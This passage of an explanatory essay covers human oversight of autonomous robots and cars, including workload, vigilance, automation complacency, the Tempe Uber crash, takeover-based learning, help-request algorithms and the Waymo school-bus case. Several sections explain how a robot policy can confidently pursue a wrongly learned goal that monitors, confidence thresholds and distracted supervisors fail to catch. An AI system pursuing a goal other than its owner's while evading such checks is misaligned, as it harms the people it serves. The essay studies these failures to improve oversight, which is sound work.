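A secondary task gives a more continuous measure of workload. For example, the person taps a rhythm while doing the main task, and their tapping errors indicate how much capacity the main task leaves. But tapping also takes attention, and people may not divide their effort as instructed.

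Pupils widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker can record this many times a second. But Aygun, Fu and colleagues point out in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* that pupils respond much more strongly to light. Heart and skin sensors avoid that problem, but the person has to wear them, and the signals vary between people and pick up noise.

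Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, used a camera to estimate the mental demand on ten people as they assembled a gearbox with a robot. Their software tracked each person's head and hands, and based the estimate on where they faced, how often that changed and when their hands hesitated. The estimate was significantly associated with features of the heart signal in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues call it a behavioural proxy, not a direct measure of workload. A camera also can't show whether a supervisor who is facing the robot has understood where it is going.

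The measures can also disagree. In Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, 24 people steered a real arm along a ten-second curve while tapping a rhythm. The software blended their steering with the robot's own:

commanded position = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

When the robot's autonomy level, γ, rose from 0.2 to 0.8, people reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, and their average tracking error fell from 2.2 to 0.8 cm. But neither their tapping nor their pupils changed clearly, possibly because people put more effort into a task they enjoyed. Participants repeatedly said that high autonomy made accurate tracking "more manageable and interesting". Pan and colleagues leave open which measure best reflects actual workload.

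People trusted the robot more as its autonomy increased, and that trust was justified because its controller was very accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed the robot following the wrong curve. Someone who feels less burdened and trusts the robot more has less reason to check it.

### Is there a numerical limit?

The redline is the point at which workload becomes too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that a useful redline for NASA-TLX across different tasks was still a long way off, because the ratings are relative. For another questionnaire, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, researchers have proposed a limit of about 40 out of 100, give or take ten. They based it mainly on laboratory tasks that kept people busy, and it has not become an agreed standard even for those tasks. It is of little use for judging the workload of someone who spends an hour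 watching a robot that needs no help.

Such a person may also report a high workload. Hart notes that watching for rare events can be extremely taxing even though the task looks undemanding, because people are bored and have to force themselves to pay attention. A score of 70 could come from an owner doing four things at once or from one struggling to keep their eyes on the arm. The first needs less to do, while the second may need a break or a more active role.

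A limit in seconds is more useful than a questionnaire score. In the kitchen, 5.5 seconds pass between the first visible sign of the wrong goal and the harm. If the owner needs 2.7 seconds to respond, as the average driver does in takeover studies, and the arm takes 0.8 seconds to finish an action chunk, two seconds remain. An owner who looks away for longer than that just as the sign appears will be too late. Two seconds is a generous estimate, because a robot's supervisor is likely to respond more slowly than the average driver.

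A manufacturer could test this directly by making the robot pursue a wrong goal at unpredictable times while people do their usual other tasks, and counting how often they stop it before harm occurs. The evidence on workload doesn't support generalizing the result beyond that robot and those tasks.

### Too much to do

OGHFA's *Workload*, a briefing for pilots, describes how performance declines once a task's demands exceed a person's capacity, and recovers only if the demands fall or the person drops other tasks. Workload can also build up over time while the task stays the same. Overloaded people tend to narrow their attention to whatever seems most urgent, which is rarely a robot that is moving smoothly.

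Aygun and colleagues deliberately overloaded people in a virtual space station. Two people and two robots had to keep up with 24 repairs to the station's power tubes, which failed at an increasing rate. Each repair required a person to switch the tube off, a robot to fix it, and a person to switch it back on. Meanwhile, the people had to mark 45 rock formations on a map as a distant rover called out the formations' positions.

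The ordinary robots announced only which wing of the station had a damaged tube. Teams working with them repaired an average of 4.5 tubes in ten minutes and marked an average of 16.6 formations correctly. Some participants never found out which tubes were damaged, or forgot about them, even though the robots kept reporting the wing.

**Robots that respond to overload.** In another ten-minute trial, the robots changed their behaviour when a participant's pupils suggested a high workload. The software first had to separate the effect of effort from that of light. Each participant looked at a screen in a headset that brightened from black to white in 18 steps, and the software fitted a curve to the pupil's response. During the task, it subtracted the size that the curve predicted for the current brightness, then smoothed, squared and smoothed the remainder again. It compared the highest value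 in the observation window with a personal threshold:

threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation came from a five-minute practice session in which the tasks piled up. Every 30 seconds, the robots checked whether either person had crossed their threshold. If so, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded people to switch the tube off. The robot could not look for new damage while it waited.

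| Average per team | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final station health | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Map positions marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The results show that the adaptive robots helped, but not that they helped because they measured workload. The adaptive robots gave people more precise information, and they spent 80% of their time in the helpful mode. Robots that switched to this mode at random 80% of the time might have done as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that staying in the helpful mode permanently would have made the team worse, but they tested neither alternative.

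The figures also come from a favourable selection of teams. Of 24 pairs, eight dropped out because of technical faults and three because the robots never detected a high workload, which left 13. Another weakness is that the pupil estimate squares the difference between the measured size and the curve's prediction, so a pupil much smaller than predicted could also count as a sign of effort.

A kitchen robot could use a similar estimate to tell when its owner was busy, and pause at those times before putting anything in water. But this method detects only high workload, so the robot wouldn't pause if its owner were bored and staring past the arm.

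### Too little to do

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half hour. Their performance declined over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

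Watching a reliable robot is a harder version of the same task. If the kitchen arm pursued a wrong goal with one plate in 1,000 and spent seven seconds on each plate, its owner would see one error in about two hours of continuous watching, compared with 48 double jumps in Mackworth's test. According to research that the NTSB reviewed after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, people are less likely to catch a failure when a system rarely fails, so making a robot more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss the errors that remain.

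People supervising automation may miss more as time passes even though they keep watching (vigilance decrement), or check less carefully because the system usually works (automation complacency). In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while automation monitored the gauges. People caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

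Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. This makes low and high workload hard to separate in a home. The owner has little to do for the robot, but bought it to free up time for other tasks, which take the attention that oversight needs.

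People who do watch may still understand less than if they were doing the task themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, then took the help away. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide. They had perceived the relevant information about as well as the others but had understood it less well. In the kitchen, an owner might see the arm near the phone but need another second or two to realise what that means.

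Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed, especially once it chose actions as well as supplying information. A VLA both chooses its actions and carries them out, so a low workload score for its supervisor may be a sign of reduced situation awareness as well as a benefit.

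### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The Uber operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and the system, keeping her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

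| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Was looking down, as she had been since about 6.0 |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | Looked down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Looked down |
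| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer round it | Looked down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path; the system held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | A collision it could not avoid; it sounded an alert and planned to slow gently | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Began to steer |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected the woman, and at 39 when it hit her. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failure was in perception and prediction, not in a learned goal, but the operator had the same task as a robot's supervisor.

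Uber's engineers had made the system hold back hard braking for one second because they were worried about false alarms. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her until the second had passed.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from the crash site, and from then on the woman was where a driver normally looks. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time. That is slightly less than the average response time in the most urgent simulator studies, though an operator with a foot already over the brake should respond faster. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

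The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first pass along the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, which would have been too long by the kitchen calculation.

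Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to a clear alert, even though she was not watching for hazards that came without one. The Volvo's own collision warning, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference with its system, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, too late if she had again taken three seconds to respond. The Volvo's automatic braking was more promising, because in Volvo's simulations it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations without any action by the driver.

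The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This may well be right, but we can't tell from a single crash how much the automation contributed to her decision to watch a show. Unlike her, Mackworth's observers were trying to pay attention. Longer breaks might help people like them, but someone who has turned to a phone needs a different safeguard.

Uber had removed such a safeguard about five months earlier, when it went from two operators per car to one. It also had cameras that could have revealed the phone use, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. It later limited time in that seat to four hours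 a shift. None of these measures depends on an estimate of the operator's workload.

### Does showing the robot's goal help?

A goal display could lower workload by sparing the supervisor the effort of inferring the target from the arm's movement, or raise it by adding one more thing to look at. For example, a tablet in Uber's cars made it simpler to record unusual events, which let the company drop the second operator, but the remaining operator then had to look away from the road to use it.

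Recent experiments suggest that extra information need not add much workload if it comes in a convenient form. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both, and then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

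| Signal | Awareness (car) | Awareness (drone) | Workload (car) | Workload (drone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera views | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vibration | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Vibration raised the awareness ratings without significantly raising workload on NASA-TLX. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions instead of eight, and workload was clearly higher with the drone whatever the signal. Workload apparently depended more on how much people had to keep track of than on how many channels the information came through.

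The awareness scores may be unreliable because participants rated their own awareness. The formula adds their ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of demand. Scores rose when the screens were off and people had only vibration, but more than half of that increase came from lower ratings of demand. An owner who has less to look at may likewise feel better informed than they are. With 18 participants, the study could also have missed a modest rise in workload. Because a tone announced every hazard and nobody had to respond quickly, the study did not test whether people would notice a hazard unprompted.

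Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, found a similar result with cameras. Thirteen people used a remote-controlled arm to cut foam with a hot wire, and saw either one camera view at a time or several together. The researchers had expected the single view to be less taxing. Eye and brain measurements showed no significant difference in workload, and people preferred seeing several views at once. But these people were steering the arm themselves, so unlike a supervisor, they had a constant reason to look at the screen.

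Neither experiment showed people a robot's goal. The closest evidence on explanation comes from Merker and colleagues, whose robot named the feature it was unsure about. This did not significantly change people's workload.

How much a display helps or burdens the supervisor probably depends on what it leaves them to do. A full reasoning trace adds more reading than anyone could keep up with. An outline around the arm's target can be read at a glance, but the owner still has to look at the right moment, perhaps once in 1,000 plates. In Tempe, even a perfect display of the car's planned path would have looked normal until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, and the operator was looking at her phone.

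Software could compare the target it reads from the robot with the owner's instruction and sound an alert only when the two differ, so the owner would not have to keep watching. The Tempe operator's three-second response to an alert suggests that this could work for a distracted person if the warning came early enough. But an owner who has learned to wait for the alert will probably become complacent and stop checking the arm, and will then not notice that its target is the phone when the software wrongly reads "plate".

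## When the person steps in and when the robot asks

An alert that sounds when the arm heads for the wrong object replaces human gating with robot gating, because software now calls for an intervention when a score crosses a threshold. Robot gating depends on how closely that score tracks real problems, rather than on the person's attention.

### Takeovers as training data

A robot that imitates demonstrations can make a small error, reach a situation the demonstrations never covered, and then make larger errors. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the partly trained policy act and has an expert supply the correct action for the situations it reaches. At each time step, the robot carries out either the expert's action or its own, chosen by a weighted coin toss. The controls then seem to lag to a human expert, which can worsen the recorded corrections.

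Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, replaced the coin toss with the person's own judgement:

1. Train a first policy on a person's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act while the person watches.
3. When the person thinks the situation is unsafe, they take over, steer back to safety and return control.
4. Add the person's actions during the takeover to the training data.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data and go back to step 2.

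Kelly and colleagues used their method to teach a car to weave between stationary cars. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The test was too short to show a reliable difference. In a footnote, they warn that the method does not suit tasks in which the person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. That would rule out using it for an arm that reaches a wine glass 1.5 seconds after the first visible sign of danger.

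Takeovers can also teach a robot that is already at work. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, treats each takeover as a criticism of what the robot did just before it. Their operator took about two seconds to react, so Sirius ignores the last 15 robot actions before a takeover. It also gives the takeovers themselves half of the total weight in training:

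weight of an example = desired share of its type / actual share of its type

Suppose that of 100 recorded actions, 20 come from demonstrations, 10 from takeovers, 10 from the moments before takeovers and 60 from the robot's other actions. Each takeover action gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each action just before a takeover gets 0. Each demonstration action keeps a weight of 1, and each of the robot's other actions gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

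Over three rounds of work and retraining, the robot succeeded more often on its own and the operator needed to control it for a smaller share of the time. But each task had only one operator, who still had to watch constantly.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that adds human takeovers to learning by trial and error. A classifier gives the robot a reward of 1 when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. When the robot starts to go wrong, a person can take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held controller that moves the arm in three dimensions. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robot succeeded nearly every time at almost all the tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as policies trained only to imitate the same amount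 of human data.

In all three methods, a takeover changes the policy without showing anyone what goal it has learned. If the owner takes over and carries the plate to the sink, this adds a training example in which the arm goes to a plate near the middle of the table. The retrained policy may have learned to go to the plate, to the largest round object, or to the middle of the table whenever something dark lies at the left edge. Each rule would reproduce the owner's movement, so the owner could not tell which one the policy had learned until the objects were arranged differently.

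HIL-SERL defines success explicitly, through a classifier its designers trained. But a policy can earn the reward throughout training and still learn a different goal, as the agent in the coin game did.

### What prompts people to take over

Some learning methods assume that people take over because the robot has just made a bad move. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* with eight people who supervised a simulated arm during training on three tasks. They used a well-trained reference policy to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was and how promising its situation was. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not the person took over. People tended instead to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

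Their corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions, and the trained robot often learned a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a takeover as a hint about what to try, not as a movement to copy exactly. On a real two-armed robot, their method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task.

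Progress here means progress towards the right goal, which the reference policy has access to. A smooth reach for the wrong object would count as a stall by this measure, but a person might not see it as one.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to testing what people notice. In the study, 27 participants (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) watched recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

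Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on obvious cues, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or going back over ground it had covered. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover by itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds as a rule, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

Waiting seems to have helped. The robot explored significantly more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced people than it did alone, while interventions by novices made no significant difference. Yet the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8) and well above the intermediate one (4.2). The statistical analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so it probably overstates how certain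 the differences between groups are.

The third tunnel system is the most relevant to wrong goals. The robot drove without serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Some of the others may never have had the chance, because their recording ended when they placed a waypoint earlier. Still, people mostly described signs that the robot was in difficulty, and an arm moving toward the phone shows none of those signs.

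Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

### How a robot decides to ask

*ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), has the robot ask when a situation is either unfamiliar or risky. To measure unfamiliarity, the designers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the same data and compare their outputs. If the copies disagree strongly, the situation is probably unlike anything in the data. For risk, another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from where it is, with later success counting for less:

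risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The person doesn't set the thresholds directly, but chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The software then places each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has met so far exceed it. At every step, the robot does the following:

1. Compute unfamiliarity and risk.
2. If either exceeds its threshold, stop acting and request a takeover.
3. During the takeover, compare the person's actions with what the policy would have done.
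4. Resume work once the two are similar and the risk is below its median.
5. After the attempt, retrain the policy on the person's actions and update the risk estimate.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the arm succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain imitation. In a separate study, ten people each looked after three simulated arms. The arms completed 9.2 tasks on average when they requested help with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when people had to decide for themselves when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, people also played a memory game between requests.

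The budget limits how often the robot interrupts, regardless of how often it fails. With a budget of 1%, the trained robot crossed the unfamiliarity threshold at 1.15% of steps and the risk threshold at 0.79%. At those rates, a robot that went wrong at one step in 20 would still ask for help at only about one step in 50.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which ties its threshold to a success rate instead. KnowNo works with robots that get their next step as a sentence from a language model. The model generates four possible steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. KnowNo discards the options whose probability is below the threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are, it asks the person to choose.

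The cutoff comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The designers collect a set of example situations, 400 in their experiments, and mark the correct option in each. They then calculate how far the model's probability for that option fell short of 1:

shortfall = 1 − probability of the correct option

If the target is success in at least 85% of new situations, the basic method sorts the 400 shortfalls and takes the 341st smallest. If that is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When it gives "put the plate in the sink" 0.55 and "put the saucepan in the sink" 0.35, it keeps both and asks. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. KnowNo reduced the amount of help by 10 to 24% compared with other ways of deciding when to ask.

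The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, but it assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that people answer correctly. It also covers only the choice of a written plan, not how the robot carries it out. If the plan names the plate but the policy that moves the arm goes to where plates stood in training, KnowNo does not detect the mistake, so the robot does not ask for help.

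### Learning when help is useful

Neither method takes into account whether a person could help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the same group as the expertise study, describes an alert policy that accounts for this. The policy learned from 134 simulated missions and records of what happened after people intervened. An alert earned a reward if the person's intervention led to new ground being explored, and a penalty if the robot made progress without help. The network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how useful an intervention would be. The robot mostly asked for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and asked more often when help looked useful.

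Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts and one with alerts from a simple rule. The rule raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

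| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts did significantly better than the simple rule on all four measures. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, a difference that could be due to chance, and people did not trust the robot significantly more. They reported using much the same cues as in the January study: the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. Alerts helped most when people were busy with the labels.

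Even the learned policy interrupted people about every 56 seconds. That may be acceptable on a ten-minute mission, but not for a robot that works in a kitchen every evening. With several robots, requests can also arrive faster than a person can answer them.

Explored area is a convenient measure of progress because it stops growing when the robot drives down a tunnel it already knows. An alert based on it could catch the error that most people missed in January. Clearing a table has no equally simple measure. If the software counted objects moved to the sink, it would count moving the phone there as progress.

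### Why most alarms can be false

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned monitor that receives the instruction and the camera images but nothing from the robot's policy. About every 0.2 seconds, it estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is finished. Trained on only 52 labelled recordings, it identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time. Its recall averaged 85.9% across phases such as picking and placing, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults it catches.

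In 40 trials on a real robot that packed reels, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12. It never triggered a recovery without cause.

A monitor can catch most faults and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 86% of faulty steps, close to RoboMonitor's 26 of 30 failures, and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 1% of steps are faulty, then 10,000 steps include 100 faulty ones and 9,900 sound ones. The monitor raises 86 real alarms and 990 false ones:

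share of alarms that are real = 86 / (86 + 990) ≈ 8%

The share of alarms that are real falls as faults become rarer. If the kitchen arm goes wrong with one plate in 1,000 and the same rates apply to each plate, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. An owner who has checked 100 alarms and found nothing will be inclined to dismiss the next one.

RoboMonitor had no false triggers, which is much better than the 10% in the example, but a monitor that raised a false alarm in 3.7% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 80 trials. With a 3.7% false-alarm rate and one bad plate in 1,000, only about one alarm in 44 would be real.

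Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring three alarming readings in a row. If the errors in successive readings were independent, the false alarm rate in the first example would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and about 87% of alarms would be real. But the monitor would catch only 64% of faults, since 0.86³ is 0.64, and waiting for three readings would take about 0.6 seconds of the owner's 5.5. Successive camera images look alike, so errors tend to repeat and the benefit would be smaller.

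### A robot that is sure of the wrong goal

Changing a threshold trades missed faults against false alarms, but it cannot help when the robot's score is as reassuring during a fault as during normal work. Suppose a robot with KnowNo gives the right option for a plate a probability of 0.93 on an ordinary evening, and gives "put the phone in the sink" 0.95 tonight. Any cutoff that made it ask about the phone would also make it ask about the plate.

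Comparing several copies of the policy doesn't solve this either. If every demonstration had the dirty plate at the left edge, each copy could learn to go to the left edge, and they would all choose the phone. Their agreement would show that they learned the same thing from the data, but not that they learned what the owner wanted. Wan and colleagues make the general point that such scores describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to success at the task.

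HG-DAgger has a related weakness, because its warning threshold comes only from dangers that people noticed. Each time a person takes over, it records how much the copies disagreed, and it averages the most recent quarter of these values to set the threshold. This worked well in simulation, where cars that started above the threshold collided 12 times as often as cars that started below it. But if the supervisor overlooked a smooth movement towards the wrong object, that case would not be included in the calculation.

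A better check uses information that the policy's confidence doesn't contain. RoboMonitor is a separate network that doesn't receive the policy's outputs, so it won't necessarily make the same errors. But Ajith and colleagues do not report separately how often it detects a robot competently handling the wrong object. TRUST, the network that corrects reasoning traces, is separate too, but it also depends on a threshold. A person watching the arm can compare what it does with what they wanted, as long as they haven't become complacent.

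### The school bus in Austin

Sometimes a robot asks at the right moment and gets the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

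The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. A signal delay seems an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still extended when the car drove on. The Austin school district had already reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and a month earlier Waymo had told the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

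This case made the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubt the companies' assurances about bad advice. Waymo wrote to the senator that its driving system "can also reject" suggestions from remote staff, and Zoox wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

A car can reject advice only if it has good reason to believe otherwise, and a car that asks a question is usually unsure. Suppose it puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and assumes that agents are right 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

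(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

The car would still have believed that the signals were probably active only if it had been more than 95% sure beforehand, and then it would hardly have needed to ask. These numbers are invented, but they show why being able to reject bad advice offers little protection when the car asked for the advice. A safer rule would also weigh the possible harm. A 7% chance of driving past children boarding a bus is too high when waiting takes a minute, so the car could stay where it was until the stop arms folded in or a second agent confirmed the answer.

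The agent's answer changed a belief that the car's next action depended on, rather than a learned goal. The car was presumably trying to reach the same destination and obey the same rule about school buses before and after the "No". Similarly, a kitchen arm holding the phone might stop and ask, "Is this a plate?" If a distracted owner says yes, the arm puts the phone in the water, even though its goal was right.

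Outsiders cannot work out how often remote staff give wrong answers. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

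## One person and many robots

The four-legged robot that Jiang and colleagues tested asked for help about every 56 seconds and took about 11 seconds to recover. Its supervisor checked labels in between, but could have looked after other robots instead. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use two quantities to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. Neglect time (NT) is the average time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the average time a person needs to bring it back to peak performance.

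Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and needs the person for IT of it. If one person looks after N identical robots, N × IT cannot be longer than the cycle, so the largest possible N is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

The four-legged robot has a neglect time of 45 seconds and an interaction time of 11 seconds, which gives a fan-out of (45 + 11)/11, or about five robots. With the simple alert rule, it asked for help every 35 seconds and took 14 seconds to recover, so the fan-out was only two. Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold, because someone who tolerates worse performance can leave each robot alone for longer.

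### Measuring how long a robot can do without help

Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software kept them away from it for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, and gave them arithmetic problems or a second robot to guide. Meanwhile it calculated the first robot's performance from moment to moment:

performance = reduction in distance to the goal / distance covered at top speed

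After 30 seconds alone, a robot that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that needed a joystick or a new instruction at each junction had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. Eight people then guided a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris between instructions. Waypoints had less of an advantage there, because the robot's estimate of its position was often slightly wrong and it did not always drive to the spot the person had marked.

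To test whether such measurements predict how a team performs, the researchers measured two kinds of robot with 13 people and used a model to calculate how long teams of three robots would take to reach nine goals. Another 24 people then supervised those teams. The predicted times were close to the actual times in simple mazes, and the model ranked the four team types almost correctly. But in complex mazes, some teams finished much sooner than predicted, because their overloaded supervisors spread the robots out and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The model treats robots as independent, so it could not predict this strategy.

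### Waiting and switching

The formula also assumes that robots never need help at the same time. Five robots fit only if they need it one after another, and real robots sometimes don't. Suppose the 45 and 11 seconds are averages and the actual times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. By a standard queueing calculation for five robots, the person is then idle 21% of the time, yet on average one robot is waiting. Each request waits about 13 seconds, which is longer than the help itself takes.

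The person also needs time to work out what the next robot is doing. If this switching time, S, is five seconds, the fan-out falls from five robots to three:

(NT + IT) / (IT + S) = 56 / 16 = 3.5

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) extended their model to include switching time and how people choose which robot to help next. Sixteen people had eight minutes to collect objects from a simulated building using two, four, six or eight robots. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots.

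People with eight robots could have scored as well as with six by leaving two outside, but only three people did. Most sent in too many and then rushed to get them out in the last minute, even though the screen showed which robots were at risk of being left behind. Crandall and colleagues tested software that recommended which robot to help, and concluded that such advice should guide people rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make its model's predictions wrong.

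### A wrong goal does not look like neglect

Neglect time ends when the robot's performance drops. The researchers could detect that drop because they had set the goal and could calculate the robot's distance from it. A supervisor watching an arm move smoothly towards a phone has no such measurement, and nothing about the movement suggests that the robot needs help.

The formula can therefore give far too high an answer for a reliable robot. Suppose a kitchen arm pursues the wrong goal with one plate in 1,000, spends seven seconds on each plate and needs 30 seconds of help after an error. Its neglect time is about 7,000 seconds, so the fan-out is 7,030/30, or 234 robots. But to stop an arm in time, the supervisor can look away from it for only about two seconds. With one-second glances, they could watch three arms at most, and only if they did nothing else. The figure of 234 would be realistic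 only if every arm requested help as soon as it pursued the wrong goal, but an arm that has high confidence in that goal will not request help.

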